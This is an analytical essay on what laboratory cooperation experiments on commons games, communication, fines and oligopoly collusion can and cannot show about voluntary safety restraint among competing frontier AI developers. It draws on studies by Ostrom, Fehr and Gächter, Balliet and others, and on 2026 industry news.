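# What cooperation experiments can and cannot show about restraint among AI developers

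## What is being compared when commons games are applied to AI companies

In cooperation experiments, researchers pay people to play simple games that set private gain against the good of a group. The players are mostly students, a session lasts about an hour, and each player's earnings depend on everyone's choices. The method is fairly young. Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, count almost no peer-reviewed papers in experimental economics before the mid-1960s and more than 200 a year by 1998. One of the method's best-known results is that people who share a fund or a resource often take less than they could, at least when they can talk, watch one another and choose rules with penalties.

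That result appeals to people worried about the race between frontier developers, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable. If strangers in a laboratory can hold back, perhaps competing companies can too. Whether that follows depends on how similar the two situations are in the respects that affect restraint.

### Restraint

Restraint here means that a developer gives up a gain in speed or capability for the sake of safety. A developer can pause training, as OpenAI did for two weeks in the summer of 2026, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026). It can also keep a finished model off the market or accept a cap on what it builds. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives more modest examples, such as a speed limit on a self-driving car or a refusal to build a facial-recognition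 system that could undermine civil liberties.

Their term is responsible development, which they define by its outcome, meaning that most people would find both the level of risk and the level of evidence behind the risk estimates tolerable. Restraint is narrower, because it means deliberately giving up speed. A company that hires fifty extra testers and still ships on the planned day has developed its model more responsibly without slowing down. In practice the two will often go together, because staff and money spent on safety could usually have been used to move faster. A delay caused by late chips is not restraint, and outsiders cannot always tell whether a delay was deliberate.

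### The dilemma in numbers

In a social dilemma, each party gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. The public-goods game is the standard laboratory version. Four players receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund by 1.6 and divides it equally, so each token in it returns 0.4 tokens to every player, regardless of who contributed it.

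If all four players contribute all their tokens, the fund holds 80 and each player earns 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the three earn 24 each, and the free-rider gets the same 24 plus the 20 he kept, for a total of 44.

| Players who pay all 20 tokens | Each payer earns | Each free-rider earns |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – |
| 3 | 24 | 44 |
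| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 |
| 0 | – | 20 |

A player who keeps his tokens ends up with 12 more than if he had contributed them, whatever the other three do. Each player's payoff is *e* − *g* + β*G*, where *e* is the starting sum, *g* the player's own contribution, *G* the total in the fund and β the return each player receives per token in the fund. The dilemma exists whenever β is below 1 and β times the number of players is above 1. Here those values are 0.4 and 1.6.

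Real players do not follow the arithmetic. Levitt and List give about half the starting sum as the usual contribution when people play once, which in this version would leave everyone with 26 tokens. Over many rounds the contributions of many players slide towards zero. Much of the experimental work consists of adding something, such as conversation or fines, and seeing whether the slide stops. (The common-pool resource game has a similar logic, except that players draw on a shared resource whose return falls as total use rises, and cooperating means taking less.)

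When the game is applied to AI companies, paying represents restraint and keeping the money represents speed. Askell and colleagues describe a race in which one company cuts its safety spending to move faster, which worsens its rivals' expected positions, so they cut theirs too. The companies end up in roughly the same positions they would have held anyway, but with riskier systems.

The token game affects only its four players, whereas an unsafe AI system can harm people who never bought it and had no say in building it. An outcome can therefore be good for the players but bad for people overall, or the reverse. A price war, for example, is a social dilemma for the companies in it, but their customers benefit when the companies fail to cooperate.

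### Three uses of an experiment

The argument for applying commons games to AI companies is that players in a social dilemma restrained themselves once certain conditions held, frontier developers are in the same kind of dilemma, and so developers could restrain themselves if somebody brought those conditions about. Theorists draw similar inferences from models without human players. In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, LaCroix and Mohseni model AI policy agreements mathematically and conclude, among other things, that cooperation is more likely when it requires less sacrifice and when groups are small and decentralised, and that bundling many proposals together may make it less likely.

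How strong the inference is depends on what the experiment is used to show. One sound experiment in which rivals hold back without a government forcing them refutes the claim that they never do. It proves that such restraint is possible, which is easy to prove, but it does not show how often rivals restrain themselves.

An experiment can also test a mechanism. The researcher runs two sets of groups that differ in one condition, such as whether players may talk, and checks whether cooperation changes in the predicted direction. The finding is then about the effect of talking on cooperation, other things being equal.

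A forecast requires far more than a proof of possibility. It must include a specific target and an estimated size, such as the chance that five particular companies would keep a two-year agreement. Few experimenters offer such forecasts. Mittone and Guala (2005), in *Experiments in Economics*, note that many experiments have no specific real-world target and instead add to a "library of robust phenomena" that others can draw on case by case. Problems arise when a reader takes a proof of possibility from that library and uses it as a forecast.

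### The dispute over external validity

External validity is whether an experimental result also holds for other people, stakes and settings. Levitt and List, the best-known sceptics, argue that behaviour in the laboratory depends on money and at least five other things: moral considerations, how closely others scrutinise the player, the context of the decision, who volunteers, and the size of the stakes. In their model, a person weighs wealth against a moral cost, and scrutiny raises that cost. Since subjects know that a researcher is recording their choices, they should appear kinder in the laboratory than they are elsewhere.

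List's 2006 study of sports-card dealers found that, in the laboratory, they gave better cards to buyers who offered more, although no rule obliged them to. List then sent buyers to dealers at a card show without telling the dealers they were being studied. The link between price and quality largely disappeared, except where buyers could verify the quality and might come back. The result gives reason to doubt that restraint in the laboratory would carry over to AI companies, but verification and repeat dealings are conditions one can look for among them.

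The experiments give mixed evidence on whether the size of the stakes affects how much people share. In one study, the median gift to a stranger fell from 40 to 20 per cent of the sum available when that sum rose from $10 to $100. Another team found no perceptible difference between $10 and $40.

The economist Colin Camerer replied that these differences affect behaviour less than Levitt and List suppose, and that experimenters can remove most of them when they need to. He also argued that an experiment must carry over to its target if it is meant to guide policy, but not if it is meant to uncover general principles. Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), who report the exchange in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, think he conceded too much, since a principle that held only in the laboratory would hardly be general. They also think both sides were arguing about the wrong thing,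 because the direction of a laboratory effect ought to hold elsewhere, but hardly anyone expects its size to.

Their reasoning implies that the size of an effect is harder to carry over from the laboratory to the world than its direction. If an experiment studies communication, the size carries over only if the effect of communication is linear and independent of everything else that influences the outcome, which is a strong assumption. For the direction to carry over, it is enough that more communication never has the opposite effect and that no difference between the laboratory and the world reverses the effect. A difference therefore matters only if it changes how people respond to the condition being studied. Students are younger than chief executives, but that is an objection only if someone can explain why age would change the effect of talking or of the threat of a fine.

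Laboratory results sometimes reverse in the field. Theory and laboratory studies agreed that all-pay charity auctions, in which every bidder pays, would raise more money than other methods. In field trials they raised less, because real donors could decline to take part. Kessler and Vesterlund attribute this to a flaw in the model behind the experiments, not in laboratory methods. That is fair, but anyone who had relied on the result would still have expected the opposite of what happened. Typical commons games leave out something similar, since players cannot leave and newcomers cannot join.

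In *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, Al-Ubaydli and List reply to Camerer that nobody can draw strong conclusions about whether laboratory results apply in the field until researchers have run more field experiments that bridge the two.

The philosopher Francesco Guala treats that step as reasoning by analogy. According to *Extrapolation of Experimental Results through Analogical Reasoning from Latent Classes* (2019), the researcher needs four things: the conditions set up in the laboratory, the result they produced, the known features of the target, and observations from the target. If the two sides match in every respect currently known to be relevant, the cause found in the laboratory probably operates in the target as well. Guala's example is the auctioning of drilling tracts on the American continental shelf, where companies seemed to overpay. One explanation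 was the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates a tract's value wins it. In the laboratory, public information about the item's value lowered the bids. In the field, companies made higher profits on tracts about which more was publicly known. There was good reason to apply the laboratory explanation to the real auctions only once the field data fitted the laboratory results.

Judging whether a target resembles an experiment closely enough requires knowing a lot about the target, perhaps so much that the experiment becomes unnecessary. To get around this problem, Guala and Mittone recommend, in the working paper behind their article, that critics name a specific difference between the two, which can then be built into the experiment to see whether the result changes. For example, a critic who thinks that managers differ from students should test managers.

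The laboratory result that matters most to hopes about AI companies is that players cooperate more when they can pay to punish free-riders. Guala (2010), in *Reciprocity*, has little doubt about this result. But he finds that neither the ethnographic record of punishment without a central authority nor the history of institutions for managing commons supports the wider claim that such punishment sustains cooperation outside the laboratory. Reiss (2018), in *Against external validity*, objects to asking whether a laboratory result carries over to other settings, which he thinks encourages poor reasoning from evidence. He has a point, because starting from the game encourages people to look for ways the companies resemble it. It seems better to start from the companies.

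### Frontier AI competition in late 2026

Five features of the competition could plausibly change whether restraint holds.

**Number and gaps.** The field is small, with about as many players as a laboratory group. *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, September 2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia among the signatories of a voluntary White House accord that month. Several Chinese developers follow. The gaps at the top are narrow. *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (Artificial Analysis, September 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied at 53 on the testing firm's composite index. Another Anthropic model reached 58 later that month. Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 for its own model in *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (SiliconANGLE, September 2026). Companies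 this close together have more to gain from a rival's pause than they would if the gaps were wide.

**Stakes and inequality.** The four players above start with 20 tokens each, but AI companies have unequal resources. OpenAI is seeking at least $30 billion from investors, according to Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports*. Alphabet, Google's parent, plans $195 to $205 billion in capital spending this year, according to SiliconANGLE (July 2026), in *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again*. Alphabet can also rely on its search business. A six-month pause would affect the two companies very differently, so a rule that treats them alike could look fair to one and ruinous to the other.

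**Who decides.** In most games one person decides and bears the result. A company's chief executive answers to a board and investors, and depends on staff who can leave. An Anthropic researcher left in September with a warning that AI could kill all humans, NDTV reported that month. Governments also influence the decision. The White House accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). All of this could make a company steadier than a student playing the game or less able to keep its word, and reflection alone can't settle which.

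Anyone can test a released model, but AI companies' monitoring of one another's training runs and internal models is imperfect, meaning that they see one another's actions late, with errors or not at all. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, Anadolu Agency, July 2026). In October, OpenAI published a large batch of mathematics from what The Next Web (October 2026) called in its title "a model it has not released". Rivals could read the proofs but could not examine the model.

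One success could settle the contest if its payoff were decisive, meaning so large or so final that later retaliation would not matter. The usual candidate is AI that speeds up AI research. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (September 2026) reports that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's research and development work as of August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models did the rating. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) give a less favourable assessment in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, where AI agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results.

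In 2019 Askell and colleagues called the case for a definite finishing line speculative and thought it at least as worthwhile to analyse a perpetual race, in which companies keep struggling to stay ahead. They warned that a sudden leap in progress would make the race more like a game played once and remove much of the incentive to cooperate. The 2026 figures make such a leap more plausible but do not show that it is coming. Of the five features, this one could weaken the analogy most, because much of the cooperation in repeated games depends on players expecting another round.

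### An earlier checklist

Askell and colleagues, who all listed OpenAI as their affiliation, drew up their own checklist of five conditions. Each condition corresponds to a number in the token game if one treats the other three players as a block that either contributes all its tokens or keeps them all.

| Condition | What it requires | In the token game |
|---|---|---|
| High Trust | Confidence that the others will cooperate | probability *p* |
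| Shared Upside | A high value on everyone cooperating | 32 |
| Low Exposure | A small loss from cooperating alone | 8, against 20 |
| Low Advantage | A small gain from exploiting the others | 44, against 32 |
| Shared Downside | A low value on nobody cooperating | 20 |

A self-interested player should pay if 32*p* + 8(1 − *p*) is greater than 44*p* + 20(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the others pay. The first amount is 12 lower at every value of *p*, so trust alone won't persuade such a player to pay. If anyone who free-rides while the others pay is fined 20 tokens, the 44 drops to 24, and paying becomes the better choice once *p* passes 0.6. Trust starts to matter only after something has changed the payoffs. According to Askell and colleagues, regulation, liability, customers who pay less for unsafe products, or the prospect of meeting again can do this.

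Their conditions overlap with the five features above. For example, when the leading companies are close together, each has more to gain from exploiting a rival's restraint, which also makes each less confident that the others will hold back. The checklist assumes, as its authors admit, that companies either cooperate or defect, do so on purpose, and can tell which the others have done. Real companies can spend a little less on safety than they promised, or fail to foresee the effects of spending too little, and an agreement may be too vague for anyone to tell whether they have broken it.

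## Laboratory commons games with communication and sanctions

The best-known laboratory evidence that people can look after a shared resource without an outside enforcer comes from *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992). The paper disputed a common assumption of political theory, that people facing a strong temptation cannot make credible promises unless somebody outside the group enforces them. This assumption matters for AI because no outside body can yet hold all the frontier developers, American and Chinese, to an agreement. In the paper's commons games, players could make promises, fine one another, or do both.

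### The game and its arithmetic

In each round, eight players receive either 10 or 25 tokens each and divide them between two uses. A token in the safe use returns 5 units, whatever the other players do. The shared resource returns 23*X* − 0.25*X*² in total, where *X* is the total number of tokens put into it, and each player receives a share in proportion to the tokens they put in. EconPort's *Investment Game*, a page in an online handbook of experimental economics, gives these figures for a later version of the game. They lead to the same predictions that *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* (Ostrom, 2002) reports for the original.

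Each token in the shared resource earns 23 − 0.25*X*, where *X* is the total number of tokens there. When *X* is small, a token earns far more than the 5 it would earn in the safe use, but each added token lowers the return on all the others, much as an extra boat on a fishing ground lowers every other boat's catch. At 72 tokens the two uses pay the same, and beyond that the shared resource pays less.

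The group's gain from the resource, beyond the safe return, is 18*X* − 0.25*X*². This reaches its maximum of 324 units when 18 − 0.5*X* = 0, which means 36 tokens in the resource, or 4.5 per player.

A player who cares only about his own earnings chooses *x*, the number of tokens he puts in, to maximise his gain of *x*(18 − 0.25(*Y* + *x*)), where *Y* is the total put in by the other seven. His gain peaks where 18 − 0.25*Y* − 0.5*x* = 0. If all eight players reason this way, *Y* is 7*x*, so 18 = 2.25*x* and each puts in 8 tokens. The total is then 64 tokens, and the group gains 128 units. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can earn more by changing only his own choice. Net yield, the group's gain as a percentage of the maximum, is 128 out of 324, or a little over 39 per cent.

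Neither total depends on whether players hold 10 or 25 tokens, so in theory the size of the endowment should not matter. But a player with more tokens can gain more by breaking an agreement. Suppose all eight agree to put in 4.5 tokens, which gains each of them 40.5 units. A player with 10 tokens who breaks the agreement by putting in all 10 gains about 76, and the other seven drop to 34 each. A player with 25 tokens does best by putting in about 20, gaining more than 100 while the others drop to 23 each. Ostrom compares the small endowment to farmers cutting trees with handsaws and the large one to farmers with chain saws. Computing power may have the same effect among AI developers, since a company with more of it can gain more from a short breach.

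Players who could not talk overused the resource, as the theory predicts. Groups with 10 tokens per player reached a net yield of 34 per cent, and groups with 25 reached 21 per cent, well below the equilibrium. But the theory described individuals poorly. Ostrom reports that in many sessions no player chose the equilibrium amount, even when the average came close to it. EconPort describes a pulsing pattern in which players put in many tokens, drove the return down, withdrew and soon put in many again. Some explained afterwards that they had simply put in more whenever the shared resource paid better per token than the safe use. Some of the overuse may therefore have come from confusion, and talk might help merely by clearing it up.

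### What talk and fines did

Players who could talk met face to face. They worked out which total would earn the group the most, agreed how to divide it, and then made their decisions privately and anonymously. The experimenters did not enforce these agreements. Some groups met once, and others met before every round.

In the sessions with fines, players could see after each round how many tokens each other player had put in, listed by computer number. After ten such rounds, they could also pay a fee to fine anyone they chose. A fined player learned the amount but not who had imposed it. In most of these sessions the experimenters required the system, but some groups met and then voted on whether to have it. The table gives the average results for players with 25 tokens, as Ostrom reports them.

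| Treatment | Net yield | Net yield after fees and fines | Defection from agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | 21% | – | – |
| One talk | 55% | – | 25% |
| Talk before every round | 73% | – | 13% |
| Imposed fines, no talk | 37% | 9% | – |
| Imposed fines, one talk | 85% | 67% | – |
| One talk, then a vote for fines | 93% | 90% | 4% |

When players could fine each other but not talk, groups ended up poorer than they would have been with no rules at all. Players sensibly aimed most fines at those who had invested the most in the shared resource, but they fined too often. Ostrom suspects that they enjoyed it, and that some were retaliating against people they believed had fined them. Fines took 28 points off net yield when nobody could talk, 18 after a single conversation, and only 3 in groups that had voted for them. In those groups, the possibility of a fine, agreed beforehand,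 seems to have restrained players more than the fines themselves did.

Players who talked before every round, with no fines, ended up with more (73 per cent) than players who talked once and faced imposed fines (67 per cent). This counts against reading these experiments as showing that agreements need enforcement. With 10 tokens per player, repeated talk alone brought groups to 99 per cent. Even groups that had to pay to talk reached about 80 per cent.

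The last row of the table is weaker evidence for letting rivals choose their own penalties than it appears, because it covers only the groups that voted for fines. Those groups may have contained more cooperative people, who would have done well anyway. Players in the talk-only sessions also saw only the group's total and never learned who had broken the agreement, so some of the gain over talk alone could have come from seeing individual choices rather than from the fines.

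If the defection rate counts individual decisions, then 13 per cent among eight players means that about one of them broke the agreement in a typical round. This does limited damage in the commons game. By the arithmetic above, if one player puts in 20 tokens while the others keep to 4.5, the group still gets about 81 per cent of the maximum, and the resource is fully restored for the next round. A single defector may do much more damage to an agreement among AI companies.

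### How far the effect of talk holds up

Experiments outside Ostrom's research programme have also commonly found that communication increases cooperation. Sally (1995), in *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, pooled 35 years of experiments and found that talking raised the rate of cooperation by about 40 percentage points. Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 results and found that communication raised cooperation by an average of 1.01 standard deviations. If cooperation followed a bell curve, the average player in a group that could talk would be more cooperative than about 84 per cent of players in groups that could not.

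By 2021, researchers had tested communication in 24 laboratory experiments on commons games, and it helped in all 24. This may partly reflect which results researchers choose to write up, but it would take a great many unpublished failures to overturn the finding.

Face-to-face discussion has a much larger effect on cooperation (1.21 in Balliet's estimate) than written messages do (0.46). A commitment posted on a company's website is closer to a written message than to a meeting, and no one is expected to reply to it. Companies that want the larger effect would presumably need their executives to meet in person, which competition law may make difficult.

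Balliet also found no detectable difference between talking before a repeated game and talking during it. But Ostrom's groups did much better when they talked every round than when they talked only once, and EconPort reports that the gain from a single talk faded after a couple of rounds. Ostrom's result deserves more weight because it comes from a direct comparison within one game, while Balliet compared studies that differ in many other ways. It suggests that one summit would not be enough.

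*Institutions and Cooperation*, the largest pooled analysis of the evidence, found that communication was associated with much larger gains in cooperation than penalties were. Jin, Spadaro and Balliet analysed 2,340 cooperation rates from prisoner's dilemmas and public-goods games. In their model's base case, communication would raise a cooperation rate of 50 per cent to about 70 per cent. Penalties would raise it to about 58 per cent among players who change partners and about 63 per cent among players who stay together. The gain from communication was larger where private and group interests conflicted more sharply, which is mildly encouraging for a race among AI developers. But the analysis excluded games with nonlinear payoffs, such as Ostrom's, and comparisons across studies cannot establish causes as well as random assignment can.

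In the same analysis, all the features that Jin and colleagues recorded, including payoffs, group size, players' ages, communication and penalties, account for only about an eighth of the variation in cooperation. Someone who knew the full design of a new laboratory game would still predict its cooperation rate badly. Predicting cooperation among five companies from the same information would be harder still.

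### Why talk works

Players in Ostrom's experiments kept most of their promises, even though no one could enforce them. Game theorists call such promises cheap talk and expect them to have no effect when players gain by breaking them. Ostrom suggests that talking lets a group work out its best joint plan, commit to it openly and build trust as members see it kept. A group that meets again can also scold cheaters. Players in the talk-only sessions did not know who had cheated, so they scolded the whole group, which seems to have worked to some extent.

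Experiments have tested the explanation from confusion by telling players which joint plan would earn the most, and it fails. In Moir (1995), players in a commons game used the resource less in the next round and then returned to their earlier behaviour. Isaac, McCue and Plott (1985) found no change in behaviour in a public-goods game. People have to agree on the plan, not just hear it from the experimenter. For AI companies, this means that a better shared understanding of the risks may do little by itself to slow the race, though many people hope it will.

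*Covenants without Swords* (Bicchieri, 2002) examines two other explanations. Conversation may make strangers feel that they belong to one group, or it may bring to mind a social norm, such as keeping promises. Bicchieri argues for the norm. The difference matters outside the laboratory because a feeling of belonging that forms in a room may not last once executives return to their own staff and investors. A norm of promise-keeping can bind people who dislike one another, but only if the promise is specific enough for them to tell when someone has broken it.

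Talk is also less useful when people have something to gain from misleading each other. In a three-player experiment, each player received a private hint about how much the common fund would pay back, and the players exchanged messages before contributing. The messages were mostly truthful, and contributions rose. When the experimenters increased the reward for exaggerating, the players became less honest and talk brought smaller gains. AI companies have similar private information about how capable and dangerous their unreleased systems are, and each has reasons to distort it.

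### Paying to punish

Penalties have worked better in public-goods games than in commons games. Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, added punishment to the four-player token game described earlier. After each round, players saw what the others had contributed and could assign them punishment points. Each point cut the target's earnings for that round by a tenth. The first two points cost the punisher one token each, and later points cost more, so assigning the maximum of ten cost 30 tokens in total.

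A selfish player would never buy a punishment point, because he would bear the cost while the whole group shared the benefit of the free-rider contributing more. If all players were selfish and knew this, nobody would fear punishment or contribute. In the experiment, however, players readily punished free-riders. In groups that stayed together for ten rounds, contributions reached about 90 per cent of the tokens, whereas without punishment they fell towards zero. Even when the experimenters reshuffled the groups after every round, so that punishers could not benefit from any later change in behaviour, players contributed nearly 60 per cent on average, against less than 20 per cent without punishment.

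In *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation Across 18 Societies*, Balliet and Van Lange (2013) pooled 83 studies with 7,361 participants and found that punishment raised cooperation more in societies where people trust one another more. This weakens the case that penalties can substitute for trust between American and Chinese companies, although a society's general level of trust is not the same as trust between two firms.

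Fines can also raise cooperation without leaving the group better off. Of seven commons experiments up to 2021 that let players fine one another, only one found a substantial gain in efficiency, and several found that fines cost players more than they gained from reduced overuse. Cognition and Culture, a website about research on culture, describes a game by Ostrom and colleagues in which players steer avatars over a grid and gather resources that grow back only if some are left. Fines alone again failed to raise net earnings. Letting players talk raised them, and part of the gain remained after the experimenters stopped the conversation.

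Some of these failures may come from stopping the game too early. *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (Gächter, Renner and Sefton, 2008) compared public-goods games of 10 and 50 rounds. Over 50 rounds, groups that could punish earned clearly more than groups that could not, because after the early fines the threat alone kept people contributing. Mutual punishment therefore brings early losses and later gains, and is worthwhile only if the players expect a long game. Companies that expect the AI race to end within a few years have less reason to set up such a system.

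Players don't punish only free-riders. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the token game with fines in 16 places around the world. In some of them, players fined high contributors as much as free-riders, and in some this cancelled the benefit of fines. Fining high contributors was more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law. Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Good Games*, let players punish whoever had punished them. About a quarter of punishments drew retaliation, cooperators became less willing to punish, and the groups earned less than groups without punishment.

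Most public-goods experiments with fines rule out retaliation by design. Companies have no such protection, and they have no right to fine one another. A developer could instead cut off a rival's access to its products, hire away its researchers or lobby for a law that hurts it. It could do the same just as easily to a rival that had kept its word, and the rival could retaliate. Companies would also often have poor information about who had done what, which makes punishment less effective in the laboratory too. On this evidence, unorganised punishment between companies is a poor basis for restraint.

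### Letting players choose the rules

If scattered fines work badly, players might do better to adopt a sanctioning regime together. Walker, Gardner, Herr and Ostrom (2000) tested a simple form of this by letting players in a commons game propose quotas for everyone and vote on them before each round. The experimenters enforced any proposal that passed. When one did, the group came close to the best possible result, and requiring unanimity worked slightly better than requiring a majority. Players used the resource more efficiently even in rounds when no proposal passed. But unequal players find it harder to agree on quotas.

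In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions*, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) had 84 participants choose, in each of 30 rounds, between a community whose members could fine and reward one another and a community that allowed neither. Each token spent on a fine took three from the target. At first only about a third chose the community with fines. By the end nearly everyone had moved there and was contributing almost everything.

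The experiment does not show that a small group of AI companies that slowed down for safety would draw in the rest. Each community in the experiment had its own fund, so people who stayed outside the strict one got nothing from its members' contributions. But AI companies that stayed outside the group would share the benefit of a safer world, and they would also gain ground in the race.

In Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl's *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (2009), four players first decided whether to join an organisation. Those who joined then voted on whether to bring it into force, which required unanimous agreement. If it came into force, members had to contribute all their tokens, while outsiders kept theirs and still received their share of the fund. In the token game, three members would each earn 24 tokens, before the cost of running the organisation, compared with 20 if nobody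 cooperated. The theory therefore predicts that three players will go ahead without the fourth.

Players often set up organisations, which raised cooperation and earnings. But they were unwilling to form one when somebody stayed outside to free-ride, even though refusing meant earning less. A pact among American developers that left out Chinese developers, or a single American holdout, would resemble the three-member organisation. The experiment suggests that companies might reject such a pact even when it would benefit them. The finding is perhaps the most relevant to AI in this literature, because it concerns who joins an agreement, which Ostrom's eight players never had to settle.

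Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2014), in *Self-Organization for Collective Action*, had groups vote to choose among no penalties, fines by fellow players, and a formal scheme that fined free-riders automatically but had its own running cost. Under standard economic theory, a group should choose the formal scheme whenever it costs less than the gains from the cooperation it makes possible. Many groups chose to fine one another instead, especially when the formal scheme was expensive, and had some success. Fines by fellow players and formal fines too small to deter anyone both worked better when groups had voted for them than when they were imposed.

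This sort of comparison raises the same doubt as Ostrom's voting groups, since people who choose penalties may already be more cooperative. In *Institutions and Behavior*, Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) had players vote on a rule that made defecting less attractive, but a computer sometimes disregarded the votes and decided whether the rule applied. They could then compare people who had voted the same way and were playing under the same rule. The rule raised cooperation more when the vote had decided it than when the computer had. Choosing a rule does seem to make people more willing to follow it, even after accounting for differences in who chooses it.

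People do not always choose rules strong enough to work. When Velez, Stranlund and Murphy (2012) ran a commons game with fishers in Colombia, four in five participants did not vote for enough enforcement to deter a self-interested player, even though they knew the resource and the problem at least as well as any student. Companies that write their own safety agreements may well choose weak rules too.

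### What the players could take for granted

These games shared several conditions that made restraint easier. Players learned at least the group's total after every round, and in the sessions with fines they saw each person's choice. They usually started with equal endowments and had little at stake; Ostrom's players took home $15 to $25 for an hour or an hour and a half. Each player decided alone and kept their own earnings, with no board, staff or investors to overrule them.

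The games also had a set number of rounds, which players in the standard designs knew beforehand. In theory, a known end should prevent cooperation, because nobody has a reason to hold back in the last round, therefore none in the round before it, and so on back to the start. People cooperated anyway, but in every round before the last they knew that another would follow under the same rules.

No one could win outright, either. A player who cheated might double his gain from the resource for one round, but he could not use the extra money to shut the others out of the next one, and the resource recovered in full however badly the group had overused it. In *Probabilistic Destruction of Common-Pool Resources* (Walker and Gardner 1992), the resource could be lost permanently. The probability of losing it rose with use, but there was a level of use at which it was safe. Players, who could not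 talk to each other, became more careful for a while, but most groups failed to stay at the safe level and destroyed the resource.

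## Experiments with few players, high stakes and unequal players

Frontier AI developers face higher stakes than the players in Ostrom's commons games and are more unequal, though the two groups differ less in number. Experimenters have varied stakes, inequality and group size separately, so we can ask whether each makes restraint harder or easier.

### Group size

Economists have long expected large groups to free-ride more than small ones, because each member of a large group makes little difference. Isaac, Walker and Williams tested this in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (1994), with 1,908 students in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. Their laboratories could not seat the largest groups, so most players logged on from campus computers over several days. These players earned extra course credit.

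Group size made no discernible difference to contributions when each token in the fund returned 0.75 tokens to every member. When the return was only 0.30, groups of 40 and 100 contributed more than groups of 4 and 10. Three groups of 40 that played for cash in a single session contributed even more, so the course credit does not explain the result.

Part of the explanation may be arithmetic. At a return of 0.30, a player who contributes one token loses 0.70 of it. He recovers the loss if the others together contribute 2.33 tokens in response (0.30 × 2.33 ≈ 0.70). That takes about 0.78 tokens from each of the other three players in a group of four, but only about 0.02 from each of the other 99 in a group of 100. A player who hopes that his example will encourage others therefore has a better chance of recovering his loss in the large group. Isaac and colleagues admit that this account is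 incomplete, because it also predicts a difference between group sizes at a return of 0.75, where they found none.

Larger groups contribute less when each member's return from a contribution shrinks as the group grows. Isaac and Walker (1988) had already found this with groups of 4 and 10 in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*. In the later study, contributions in groups of 40 fell over time when each member received 0.03 per unit contributed, much as they do in small groups at 0.30.

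So the number of AI companies matters mainly if each company's restraint is worth less in a larger field, which it probably is. If five companies build equally dangerous systems, one that stops removes about a fifth of the danger, but if fifty do, it removes only about a fiftieth and gives up just as much speed. The small number of frontier AI companies is an advantage in this respect, so this difference from the larger groups need not count against hopes of restraint.

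### Rival firms in the laboratory

In oligopoly experiments, players act as competing firms and cooperate by keeping prices high or output low. Competition law usually forbids firms from agreeing to do this, but the players still face a social dilemma, like the price war mentioned earlier.

In *Two are Few and Four are Many* (2001), Huck, Normann and Oechssler reviewed earlier experiments and ran new ones with two to five firms. Each firm chose how much to produce, and the price fell as total output rose. Two firms colluded to some extent, three produced roughly the amount that self-interest predicts, and markets with four or five never colluded. When Oechssler, Roomets and Roth let the game run for 1,200 periods, pairs of firms slowly began to collude, but no market of four became permanently collusive.

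Five or six AI companies are therefore probably too many to slow down together just by watching one another. This changes when firms can talk. In Fonseca and Normann's *Explicit vs. tacit collusion* (2012), 168 students played firms in markets of two, four, six or eight. In each round every firm named a price from 0 to 100. The firm with the lowest price sold to all 300 customers, and tied firms split the profit. There were no production costs. Most groups played first without contact and then with one minute of typed chat before each round.

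| Firms | Average price without talk | Average price with talk | Gain from talk | Continuation probability needed in theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 43 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 75 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 63 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 54 | 0.88 |

Prices were higher in all 24 markets when the firms could talk. The increase was largest with four firms, because two firms could show some restraint without talking, and eight struggled to do so even when they could talk.

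The last column shows why fewer firms should find restraint easier. The continuation probability is the chance that the game goes on for another round. If *n* firms all charge 100, each earns 1/*n* of the market's profit in every round. A firm that charges 99 takes almost the whole profit once, and then earns nothing if the others respond by cutting their prices to zero. A firm that keeps charging 100 can expect to earn 1/*n* divided by one minus the continuation probability, as a multiple of one round's market profit. Restraint is at least as profitable as undercutting if this multiple is at least 1, which requires a continuation probability of at least 1 − 1/*n*, or 0.8 with five firms.

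From the 21st round on, the game had a five-in-six chance of continuing after each round. In theory that is too low for eight firms to sustain any collusion, yet eight firms that could talk kept the price at 55 on average. Their price drifted down significantly over time, unlike prices in the smaller markets. Talk seems to help groups cooperate somewhat more than self-interest alone would support, but less reliably in larger groups.

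Another test with four firms reversed the order, allowing chat first and then closing it. The average price was 89 while the firms could talk and 67 afterwards, compared with 6 in four-firm markets that had never talked. The comparison included only six markets of each kind, and the price was falling by the end. Still, the result suggests that a period of open discussion among companies could be useful even if lawyers later stopped it.

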